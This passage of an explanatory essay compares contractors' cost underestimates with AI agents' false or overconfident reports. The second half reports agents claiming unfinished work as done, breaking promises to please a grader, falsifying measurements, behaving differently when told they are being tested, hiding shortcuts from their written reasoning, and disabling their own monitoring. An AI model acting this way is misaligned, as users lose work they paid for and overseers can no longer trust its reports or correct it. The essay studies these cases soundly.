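Individual forecasts remained poor. The UK results ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over, and varied more than the American ones. Similarly, the students who applied their past experience to a new task showed no bias on average, but their errors were as large as before. The median UK project came in about 5 percent under budget, while a few huge overruns pulled the average to 5 percent over. A treasury that gives every project an even chance of staying within its budget can therefore still run short overall.

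Other evidence is also mostly favourable. The UK government's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* reports that, with uplifts and contingencies included, rail estimates rose by only 7 percent on average across the stages of a project. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 papers and found generally positive but mixed results. In one long-running Danish public project, the method did not improve the estimates. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain. A standard uplift raises every dam's estimated cost by the same proportion, so a funder can't use it to identify which ones will overrun.

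#### How a promoter can defeat the uplift

An uplift corrects a deliberate underestimate as well as it corrects an honest one, as long as the estimator doesn't react to the uplift. According to Park, Flyvbjerg expected little from the method where political motives were the main problem. Kahneman thought it would still work if an independent body did the checking.

A promoter can defeat the uplift most easily by submitting a lower estimate. Suppose promoters usually submit 100 for projects they expect to cost 140, and the treasury adds 40 percent. A promoter who needs a figure of 112 to win approval can submit 80. If everyone does this, recorded overruns will rise to 75 percent and the treasury will raise the uplift to match. An honest promoter who submits 140 will then see her project go to ministers at 245, so she would have to understate the cost to have it judged at 140.

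A promoter can also argue for the comparison that gives a lower expected cost. For a guided busway estimated at £1 billion, the average overruns Flyvbjerg reports give an expected cost of £1.2 billion if the planner compares it with roads and £1.45 billion if she compares it with railways. Honest planners could disagree about which comparison is right, so it is hard to prove that a promoter's choice was self-serving.

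Once the uplift is in the budget, the people running the project may treat it as money to spend. If the tram line could have been built for £220 million and its managers spend the full £270 million, the accounts will show a project delivered on budget. Park's figures measure only the gap between budget and cost, so they could not reveal this. Cantarelli and colleagues mention a proposal by Flyvbjerg and others to make reserves hard to access and release them only when a genuine problem arises. Keeping the size of the reserve from the contractor would also help, because the contractor could otherwise use it as a target for claims.

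### Making a false estimate costly

Flyvbjerg argued in 2005 that better methods would do little when planners want the forecast to be wrong, and that changing their incentives mattered more. He proposed that professional bodies expel forecasters who consistently and foreseeably mislead, that courts impose penalties in the worst cases, and that forecasters share the cost of overruns caused by their bias or misrepresentation.

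A penalty deters a calculating bidder only if

chance of proof × penalty > gain from the low estimate.

If a firm gains $12 million from a false estimate and has a 4 percent chance of being found out and held liable, the penalty has to exceed $300 million to deter it. The chance may well be that low, since Hooper failed to prove his case even though Lockheed's contract cost twice its estimate. A buyer can avoid having to prove intent by penalising every large overrun, but honest forecasters will then pay for bad luck as well as bad judgement, so they will start to pad their estimates.

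Flyvbjerg also proposes that governments build only where private financiers put up at least a third of the capital without a state guarantee, because people risking their own money would check the forecasts. Park reports that before 2003, privately financed UK projects overran by 1 percent on average and conventional ones by 47 percent, but the comparison included only 11 private projects. After 2003, private projects did slightly worse than conventional ones.

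#### Using the contractor's record

A buyer can also consider a firm's past performance when awarding new work. A firm that underbids in the hope of follow-on contracts would then lose them if its record was bad. This also steers contracts away from firms that are sincerely but repeatedly too optimistic, so the buyer doesn't have to decide which kind of firm it is dealing with.

The record can mislead, though, if it measures the wrong thing. A contractor that bids low, absorbs the loss and delivers on time will look excellent, while one whose customer kept changing the job may look terrible. Officials also need some freedom to act on what they know. *The Effect of Discretion on Procurement Performance* warns that removing this freedom can keep them from building productive long-term relationships with suppliers. The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, allows public buyers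 to exclude a supplier that performed badly on an earlier contract, but exclusion is a weak threat where few firms can do the work. The US Air Force plans to buy up to 75 more tankers from Boeing without a competition, even though Boeing delivered the first ones late.

#### What a fixed price filters out

A fixed price makes a contractor pay for its own underestimate, which matters most to a firm that foresees the loss. Suppose a firm knows a job will cost 150. Under cost reimbursement, it can state a cost of 100, win the contract, and let the buyer pay the rest. At a fixed price of 100, it would lose 50, so it will bid at least 150 unless it can recover the difference.

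A firm that sincerely expects the job to cost 90 will bid 100 under either contract. Switching to a fixed price can therefore drive away the firm that knew the true cost and give the job to the one that honestly underestimated it. The winner can then absorb the loss, as Boeing has, dispute who caused it, or leave, as Accenture left the NHS programme. The buyer may get a bargain if the winner absorbs the loss, but otherwise it may have to pay someone else to finish the job.

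The White House's April 2026 order making fixed prices the US default should therefore help most with routine work whose cost contractors can predict. The order exempts the early development of major systems from its approval requirement, so agencies remain free to avoid fixed prices where honest optimism does the most damage.

### When the lowest price picks the wrong firm

If low bids win mainly because they contain the largest errors, the buyer can reject the most suspicious ones. The UK's Procurement Act allows a buyer to disregard a price it considers abnormally low, but only after giving the bidder a chance to show that it can do the work for that price. US agencies may reject a fixed price as unrealistically low only if they told bidders beforehand that they would check.

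Such a check can catch a gross error. Suppose the bids are 70, 97, 100, 103 and 106. The bidder at 70 may have left something out, may plan to recover the money later, or may have idle crews nearby. Asking its engineers to explain their figures may not reveal whether the bid is deliberately low, because a sincere optimist will explain them with conviction and a strategic bidder will have prepared an answer. If the buyer rejects the bid of 70, it takes the one at 97, which may also be too low because choosing the lowest bid tends to select underestimates.

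A bidder may also be able to offer a low price because it can abandon the job for a small penalty. Decarolis (2018) models this in *Comparing Public Procurement Auctions*. Suppose a job costs 90 four times in five and 140 otherwise, for an average of 100. A firm that always finishes has to charge 100 to break even. A firm that can abandon the job for a penalty of 10 breaks even at 92.5, because it earns 2.5 when the job costs 90 and loses only the penalty when it costs 140. Both firms know exactly what the job might cost, but awarding it to the lowest bidder selects the firm more likely to abandon it.

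#### Awarding the contract to the average bid

Several countries, including Italy, Japan and Chile, have tried to avoid these problems by choosing the bid closest to an average. If five bidders honestly estimate a job that costs 100, the lowest estimate averages 88.4 but the mean of all five is close to 100, so the rule appears to correct for the winner's curse.

Unfortunately, the rule also changes how firms bid. To win, a firm has to guess what the others will offer, and its own costs hardly matter. If everyone else bids the maximum price the buyer will accept, a firm that bids lower is further from the average and loses. In Decarolis's model of the Italian rule, all firms therefore bid the maximum and the winner is drawn by lot. In Turin, however, bids clustered at about 18 percent below the maximum, because firms could look up the discounts that had won before. The rule also encouraged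 collusion, because a group of firms could submit several bids to shift the average.

Decarolis estimates from road contracts in northern Italy that average-bid auctions fail to select the lowest bidder two thirds of the time and raise the average cost of production by a sixth. The buyer avoids the most reckless bidder but loses most of the benefit of choosing a low-cost firm.

#### What happened when Turin changed the rule

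In January 2003, after a collusion case involving about 95 firms became public, the Municipality of Turin switched to awarding contracts to the lowest bidder. The County of Turin followed two months later. A legal challenge by the central government kept other authorities from doing the same until 2006. *Awarding Price, Contract Performance and Bids Screening* (Decarolis, 2013) could therefore compare Turin with similar authorities that still based awards on the average bid.

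| Effect of the switch | Municipality | County |
|---|---|---|
| Winning discount, as a share of the maximum price | +13 points | +8 points |
| Cost overrun, as a share of the maximum price | +6 points | about +2 points, could be chance |
| Delay, as a share of the planned duration | +28 points | about +9 points, could be chance |
| Days taken to award the contract | +24 to 34 | +35 to 59 |

On a job with a maximum price of €1 million, the municipality saved about €130,000 when it signed the contract and then paid about €60,000 more in overruns. Decarolis's estimates imply that it lost between a third and a half of its savings to overruns, although in his summary he gives the loss as at least half. It still saved money overall, but its projects finished later.

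The county took longer to award each contract, so closer checking of low bids may explain its smaller discount and better performance. If so, the county gave up some of the initial saving but recovered much of it through smaller overruns. But the county also had less money to pay for overruns, so contractors may have had less hope of getting extra payments from it.

Decarolis's results don't establish why the low bidders overran. He points out that strategic bidding, skimping on precautions and the winner's curse could all produce the overruns. His recommendation doesn't depend on the cause. He would keep awarding contracts to low bidders but protect the buyer better, for example with stricter qualification rules, central screening of bids and performance bonds. In his data, Italian guarantees usually covered about a fifth of the contract's value, while US federal law requires bonds for the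 whole value of public works.

### What helps whatever the cause

An independent cost estimate, made by someone who gains nothing if the project goes ahead, can expose a lie, correct honest optimism, or show a buyer that the lowest bid is unrealistic. Lorell and colleagues advise weapons planners to rely heavily on what a weapon's predecessors cost and to distrust claims that a new method will make this one much cheaper. This is the outside view, which an independent estimator has less reason to avoid.

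An independent estimate helps only if officials act on it, which they failed to do in many of the Air Force's worst programmes. In 2009, the US Congress tried to strengthen independent estimates by creating the Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose director answers to the Secretary of Defense instead of the armed services. The Sentinel missile's estimate still rose by 81 percent in the four years after the programme's approval in 2020. One programme can't show whether estimates have improved on average, and McNicol's comparison of cost growth ended with programmes approved in 2009. But Sentinel points to a limit of the reform, which is that independent estimators can remove a programme office's bias but can't accurately price launch facilities that nobody has designed.

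*Cost-realism analysis* applies a similar check to each bid on a cost-reimbursement contract. The buyer estimates what each firm's plan will probably cost and compares those estimates instead of the firms' own figures. If one firm submits 80 and another 95, but the buyer's analysts expect 110 and 100, the second firm has the cheaper offer. The first firm gains nothing from its low figure, whether or not it believed that figure. The danger is that analysts will raise the estimate for a firm that really has found a cheaper method. Boeing's trainer aircraft cost the company far more than its bid, but apparently still less than the Air Force had predicted.

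A buyer can also pay for prototypes before it agrees a production price. This replaces some of the assumptions in an honest estimate with test results, and it leaves a strategic bidder fewer predictable changes to exploit. It also reduces the underestimate that comes from choosing the lowest bid. If five firms bid with typical errors of 10 percent, the winner underestimates the cost by an average of 11.6 percent. If two firms build prototypes first and their errors shrink to 4 percent, the average underestimate falls to about 2 percent. However, the buyer pays for two designs and gives up the lower profit margins that five competitors might have accepted.

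Lorell and colleagues studied six of the Air Force's worst programmes and found that five combined immature technology with complex integration when the Pentagon approved full development. Testing a prototype can resolve some of the uncertainty about cost, but not all of it, as Boeing found with its test-flown trainer.

The table compares the remedies by the cause of the low estimate, assuming that bidders and promoters know the rules and respond to them.

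| Remedy | Deliberate underestimate | Honest optimism | Selection of the lowest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Works until promoters lower their first figure or choose the class | Corrects the average but not each project | Corrects the budget if the class is measured from winning bids |
| Penalties for false estimates | Deter if proof is likely | Little effect on a sincere forecaster | No effect |
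| Past performance | Deters firms that need later work | Steers work away from repeat optimists | Little effect; may punish unlucky winners |
| Fixed price | Deters unless the firm can recover its loss | Leaves the firm with losses, disputes or a reason to exit | Moves the loss to the winner |
| Rejecting abnormally low bids | Stops crude underbidding | Catches gross errors | Removes only the most extreme bids |
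| Average-bid auction | Removes the reward for the lowest bid | Removes the reward for the lowest bid | Avoids the lowest bid but picks almost at random |
| Independent estimate | Exposes the low figure if officials use it | Corrects the figure unless the design is too uncertain | Warns when the winner is far too low |
| Cost-realism analysis | Removes most of the reward for understating | Corrects the comparison between bids | Reduces the advantage of a large error |
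| Prototypes before a price | Leave fewer changes to exploit | Replace some assumptions with results | Narrow the spread of estimates |

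## When AI agents misreport their work, is it deception or error?

Someone who oversees an AI agent usually has better records than any of the A-12's investigators had. She can often read a log of every file the agent opened and every command it ran, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote as it worked. She can quickly use these records to find out that a report is false, but it is much harder to tell from them why it is false.

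*Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) gives an example from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. A user gave Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, 80 files to check and fix. The agent reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. If this second-hand account is right, optimism can't explain the claim about the other 69 files the way it explains a low estimate for a tunnel, because the agent was describing work it was supposed to have finished already. It may have lost track of what it had done, or it may have produced the report the user wanted to see.

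### What would make a report deceptive?

An AI agent's report is deceptive if it conflicts with what the agent otherwise represents as true, and the agent makes the report because it serves a goal. The first condition takes the place of asking what a contractor believed. Evidence of a conflict can come from the agent's written reasoning, its actions, or its answer to the same question when nothing depends on the answer. For example, an agent might write in its reasoning that three tests failed and then report that every test passed.

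The goal behind a false report may come from the user's instructions or from training, as when developers reward high scores. For the report to count as deception, the agent doesn't need intentions like a person's. It only needs to tend to make such reports when they help it reach the goal, and not otherwise.

An overconfident agent's report matches its internal representation of the work, but both are too favourable. A confused agent has no stable representation, so its mistakes don't consistently favour any goal.

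Some cases will be hard to classify, as they were with estimators who convinced themselves their estimates were right. If developers reward an agent whenever a careless grader accepts its work, training could produce an agent that detects a failure and reports success anyway, or one that never detects it. Only the first is deceptive by this definition, even though the same reward produced both.

### Agents predict success far too often

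Overconfidence is the best documented of these failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult repairs to real software. They then asked agents built on the same models how likely each repair was to work, showing some agents only the task and others the finished repair.

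| Model | Tasks solved | Average prediction, after seeing the repair | Ranking score, before | Ranking score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. Seeing the repair seems to have made the predictions slightly worse, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair anchors the agent that reviews it. In one case, an agent that had seen only the task correctly identified the main risk and estimated a 45 percent chance of success. Another agent saw the finished repair and estimated 82 percent, but the repair failed.

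The agents making these predictions had not written the repairs themselves, so they had no work of their own to defend. Some still favoured their own model. GPT reviewers rated GPT's repairs 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, but Gemini reviewers rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than Gemini's. Every combination of reviewer and repair model was overconfident, so self-interest is unlikely to explain most of the error. The error looks more like the planning fallacy in people, although training may have rewarded confident answers in general.

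#### Two conflicting figures from the same model

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for predictions during the work. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 percent a quarter of the way through to 17 percent at three quarters, which was lower than its actual success rate. Claude's reviewers gave the finished repairs a 61 percent chance. Confidence fell about as far on the tasks Claude solved as on the ones it failed, so the drop was not much use for predicting which tasks would fail.

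In this experiment, neither the 17 nor the 61 was a good guide to whether a particular repair worked. An overseer who found both in one file might still mistake them for the equivalent of a contractor's secret estimate. Conflicting statements are weaker evidence of deceit in an AI agent than in a company, because the agent's answer depends so heavily on when and how someone asks.

The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers told reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed repairs that received a prediction of at least 70 percent fell from 72 to 45 percent. Students asked to write worst-case scenarios hardly changed their predictions, so agents may be easier to correct. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered predictions for good and bad repairs almost equally, in effect like the uplift that the UK Treasury applies to railways. A standard statistical correction would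 have worked better.

Asking several models doesn't help much if their predictions are all too optimistic. In 87 percent of cases, all three models agreed before any work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were right.

#### Older models and training for accuracy

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports the same bias on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every Llama, GPT and Claude model in the experiment overestimated how many it would solve. The more capable Claude models overestimated by less, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

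Developers can train agents to predict their own failures better. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a method that rewards an agent's stated confidence according to how the task turns out. The training made stated confidence a useful early warning of failure without reducing the agent's success at the tasks. The agent learned to predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. The clearest results came from a fairly small model in two text-based environments. Results in a third were inconclusive because the agent seldom succeeded there.

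This improvement doesn't settle whether the earlier figures were sincere, any more than it would with a contractor.

### Guessing when the answer is unknown

A model can also mislead by answering when it should have admitted it didn't know. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often this happens on its AA-Omniscience test, and the rate varies widely among leading models.

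The guessing rate is a share of the questions that a model fails to answer correctly, not of all questions. Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If one guesses on 60 percent of the remaining 400, it gives 240 wrong answers and declines to answer 160 times, while a model that guesses on 5 percent gives only 20 wrong answers.

The size of the gap between leading models suggests that developers can reduce frequent guessing, even when a model doesn't know the answer. But the rate doesn't distinguish a model that represents its wrong answer as true from one that represents it as a guess. A test of honesty would need to compare what the model represents as true with what it tells the user. Testers could ask the question neutrally several times, then ask it again in a setting where a false answer would help the model reach a goal. A model that gives the same wrong answer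 throughout is inaccurate but honest. It is dishonest if it answers correctly at first and changes its answer only when a false one would help it reach the goal.

### Do agents fail the same way each time?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

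error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind current models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, safety questions, and software repairs. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers per question. For the repairs, they recorded which of the software's automatic tests each attempt passed and measured how far that result was from passing every test.

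Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were markedly less consistent, though about as accurate on average. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though that second trend was noisy.

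Averaging several answers to the same question reduced the variance, as statistical theory predicts, but not the bias. Averaging is harder to use outside a test, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent a message usually can't undo that and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures on long, complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. But their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of total error that comes from variance, and that share can rise without accidents becoming more common. For example, if bias² falls from 60 to 20 and variance falls from 40 to 30, total error halves while error-incoherence rises from 40 to 60 percent.

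One published criticism is that "incoherence" covers failures with different causes. An agent may forget an instruction it read much earlier, fail to look up something it could easily have found, or have all the relevant information and still choose badly. Its values seem to be at fault only in the last case. The critic proposes repeating the forgotten instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. This is a good test, but the critic had not run it, and the prediction that forgetting explains most of the variance is still a guess.

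#### Honest optimism is also a bias

A sincere optimist can be as consistently wrong as a deceiver, so separating bias from variance doesn't distinguish deception from honest error. Suppose four agents each give several estimates for a job that will cost 100.

| Agent | Estimates | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere optimist | 65, 70, 75 | 900 | 17 | 2% |
| Liar that represents the cost as 100 | 65, 70, 75 | 900 | 17 | 2% |
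| Confused agent | 60, 100, 140 | 0 | 1,067 | 100% |
| Liar that understates only when it expects no check | 50, 100 | 625 | 625 | 50% |

The optimist and the first liar look identical on this measure, and the last agent looks fairly incoherent even though its estimates follow a simple rule. High variance is therefore some evidence of confusion, but only if the researcher has checked that the answers don't vary with what the agent stands to gain. The agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment would probably show a large bias, but that wouldn't be a reason to call them deceptive.

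The tasks also gave the models little to gain from a wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks had no meaningful gap between what the developers wanted and what training rewarded. They worry that where such a gap exists, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve. Such a gap could easily lead a model to claim falsely that it has finished its work, if graders reward work that looks finished.

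### False claims that the work is done

OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that Codex, its programming agent, sometimes falsely claimed to have completed "extremely difficult or impossible software engineering tasks". Nolan reports that in one example, someone had asked it to modify code that didn't exist. If an agent reports such a change as made after searching for the code and not finding it, the report contradicts its own search, whereas an agent that never searched might only be confused.

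Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour is strategic. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Nolan that recent models are more inclined to cheat and lie to reach a goal. He also described a kind of laziness, in which a model takes the easiest route to its reward and then covers it up. Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, blames the human reviewers who graded models' answers during training and preferred longer ones because they looked more thorough. Long answers cost more to produce, so developers rewarded brevity, and models may have learned to do less than users asked.

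A case from April 2026 shows the risk of inferring motives from a pattern of poor work. Stella Laurenzo, a director at the chip company AMD, audited nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the agent had become "lazy", stopping its reasoning early and choosing the easiest action instead of the best one. Anthropic later traced this behavior to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise. Anthropic had an interest in a harmless explanation, but a product change can affect thousands of sessions at once without changing the model's goals.

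### Does the behaviour change with the reward?

A better way to test for a motive is to change what the model stands to gain and keep the task the same. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, did this with OpenAI in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the method in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026). The researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but that the automatic grader rewarded finished tasks, even if the model had to lie, and the other copy learned the reverse.

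Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, although it could finish the task only by editing that file. A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. Confusion can't easily explain a difference that large. In both copies, the leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, and the behaviour followed the grader. This is about the clearest evidence available that a model's dishonesty can serve a goal, though o3 is an old model and the researchers created the conflict on purpose.

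Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a more direct kind of false report, in which GPT-5 sometimes gave auditors falsified measurements in test scenarios to avoid a regulatory violation. GPT-5 behaved deceptively less often than o3, and how often it did so depended significantly on the goals in its instructions. The falsified measurements fit the second half of the definition, but a test with a strongly worded goal is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

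*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on programming tasks that offered a tempting shortcut. On one task, the model took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent.

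peralice also found that Fable 5.2 had misdescribed some of its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its own code in ways that mattered. That is a conflict between a report and something the system had itself written, which makes simple overconfidence an unlikely explanation. The motive is less clear. The added sentence may have changed the behaviour because the model expected to be caught, or because it took the sentence as a hint that shortcuts were unwelcome. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

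### What the written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. For an overseer, this reasoning is the closest thing to a contractor's internal files. Google found a case in which an overseer would have been wrong to treat reasoning with no mention of deception as a sign of innocence.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose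 from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the penalty was applied without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the first run's penalty caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned. The experiment was small, and Google did not use it to build any product.

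Training penalized reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so reasoning that didn't mention them became more common. This doesn't show that the model was hiding anything in the sense of the definition. Something similar could happen in a firm that punished estimators for writing down high figures. After a few years its files would contain few high figures, and a court searching them would find no second estimate, whether or not the estimators still had one in mind.

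Even when a model writes down its reasoning, the reasoning can be hard to interpret. OpenAI found that after extensive training, some models reasoned so elaborately about how they might be tested or graded that researchers had difficulty answering basic questions, such as whether the model thought it was in training. A model could also recognise a safety test correctly but be wrong about which behaviour the test rewarded, which would make its answer both strategic and mistaken. In October 2026 OpenAI could not say whether an agent's false denial of something it had done was benign, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

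The same month, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 sometimes considered the effects of its behaviour on its own training. While reading transcripts of routine tests, Højmark and Newman (2026) noticed the model reasoning that a bad action now might make similar actions more likely in later models. Nobody had prompted it to do this, and the tests did not mention training or future models.

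A model would need this kind of reasoning to preserve a bad goal by behaving well during training. GLM-5.3 did not appear to be doing that. It was protecting goals that it seemed to think its developers wanted, so the finding is evidence of an ability that deception could use, not of a deceptive report. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders and rewards, and they want researchers to look for it throughout training, not only in the finished model. Training transcripts would also be the best place to see whether a false report began as a mistake that graders happened to reward, but outside researchers seldom get to read them.

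## Does the contractor record say what to expect from AI agents?

What buyers have learned from human contractors is a guide to AI agents only where the agents share the cause of the contractors' errors, and only some of those causes require intent. Overseers may be tempted to rely on the contractor record because most of them will never see transcripts from an agent's training.

### Picking the best report

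Suppose a user gives the same job to eight agents. Each does work worth 70 points out of 100 and reports its value with an error that averages zero, with a standard deviation of 10. If the user keeps the work with the highest report, that report will average 84, although none of the agents tends to exaggerate. This is the winner's curse again, except that the user picks the highest report instead of the lowest bid.

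The table also shows what happens if the true value of the work varies, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Agents | Best report, all work worth 70 | Best report, work varies | True value of the chosen work, when it varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.6 | 78.0 | 74.0 |
| 4 | 80.3 | 84.6 | 77.3 |
| 8 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 80.1 |
| 16 | 87.7 | 95.0 | 82.5 |

When the work varies, picking the best of eight reports gets her work worth about 80 instead of 70, but its reported value is 90. Using a model in which the judges have no strategy, Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives the same kind of overstatement for auction bids and for AI models that developers choose by test score.

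Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in AI models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round a model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it scored higher than the current version. When the system used the same 16 test questions throughout, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions the gap was 1 to 5 points. These were small models, and most of the rewrites after the first round made them worse, so the logged scores could rise steadily while the system stood still or declined. An overseer who found such a gap might suspect someone had faked the results. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

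### Underestimating with no contract to win

Agents also underestimate their own costs when a low figure gains them nothing. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on eight models to predict how many tokens they would use on each of 500 programming tasks, after letting them inspect the code. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and users usually pay by the token. All eight models tended to predict too few, and their predictions were only loosely correlated with actual use (0.39 at most).

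The researchers told the agents to split each job into stages and estimate each stage separately, which is the inside view. In expensive attempts, the agents often opened and edited the same files repeatedly, and a plan that assumes the job will go well would leave that out. Agents may therefore underestimate for the same reason builders do, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

Agents can be just as optimistic about their results. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, describes one that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its system scored about 17 and the baseline scored 3,395. The agent had not yet compared the two, so the remark looks more like unfounded confidence than a lie. When results were poor, agents tended to blame the settings or a lack of training time instead of their approach, much as human estimators blame specific mishaps for their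 overruns.

### When training rewards the pleasing report

Suppose a grader gives an agent one point for reporting success and none for reporting failure, but withholds the point if he checks the work and finds it broken. If he checks one report in five, an agent that reports success on a failed job earns 0.8 points on average, while one that admits the failure earns nothing. Training on these rewards will make false reports of success more common. A penalty of more than 4 points for each false report he catches would reverse the incentive.

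None of this requires intent to deceive, because such training could produce a sincerely optimistic agent as well as a deceptive one, just as a firm's promotion decisions can produce either kind of employee.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, compares a badly specified reward to a contract that leaves things out. One example is a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points. The system never finished the race and instead circled around targets that earned points. It collected the reward for apparent success without making a false statement. The A-12's builders similarly passed milestones with the work unfinished, but the Navy had approved this.

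Hägele and colleagues think that if most AI failures are accidents, research on badly chosen rewards becomes relatively more important. If they are right, an overseer should worry about overstatement even from agents with no hidden plan.

### Planning for later gains

Buying in makes sense only for a bidder that values what comes after the contract, as Boeing did with its Navy drone. An agent whose only aim is to do well on its current task has no reason to buy in.

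Agents can plan further ahead when they have a goal that rewards it. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a simulated freelance market in which agents either bid for jobs or gave up a round's income to train. Agents told to plan ahead trained in 9 percent of normal rounds and 25 percent of slump rounds, when there was little income to give up. In another experiment, one model won its jobs at an average of 55 percent of the advertised budget. The simulation didn't charge agents for the computing their work would need, so no bid could be below cost and these low bids were not buying in. Chiu and colleagues mention predatory underbidding as a danger but did not study it in depth.

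An agent can cheat a customer without planning that far ahead. In Erlei and Meub (2026), *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. The experts knew whether a customer had a big problem or a small one, and the cheap treatment fixed only small problems. In single-round games with no rules against fraud, the experts always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, whether the researchers told them to maximise their own payoff or gave them no objective. The fraud almost disappeared when the researchers told them to care only about fairness or only about the total payoff.

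The result suggests that an agent's goal matters at least as much as its opportunity to cheat. It doesn't show that an ordinary agent would cheat its user, because this was a game and even the experts given no objective were told to find a strategy for it. Fraud was also more polarised than in the same kind of experiment with people, and letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds helped less reliably.

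Other simulations also found that agents responded strongly to the rules. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o sellers misstated the quality of their goods when only buyers' ratings restrained them. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved the claim false. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents misreported thoroughly when doing so benefited them, and that rules designed to make honesty the best strategy worked even better on agents than on people.

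Penalties and deposits might therefore work on some AI agents as they do on contractors. But as *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out, a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it. Fining the company that sells an agent may lead the company to retrain it, but the fine doesn't directly affect an agent that has no stake in the company's money.

### Are contractors good evidence about agents?

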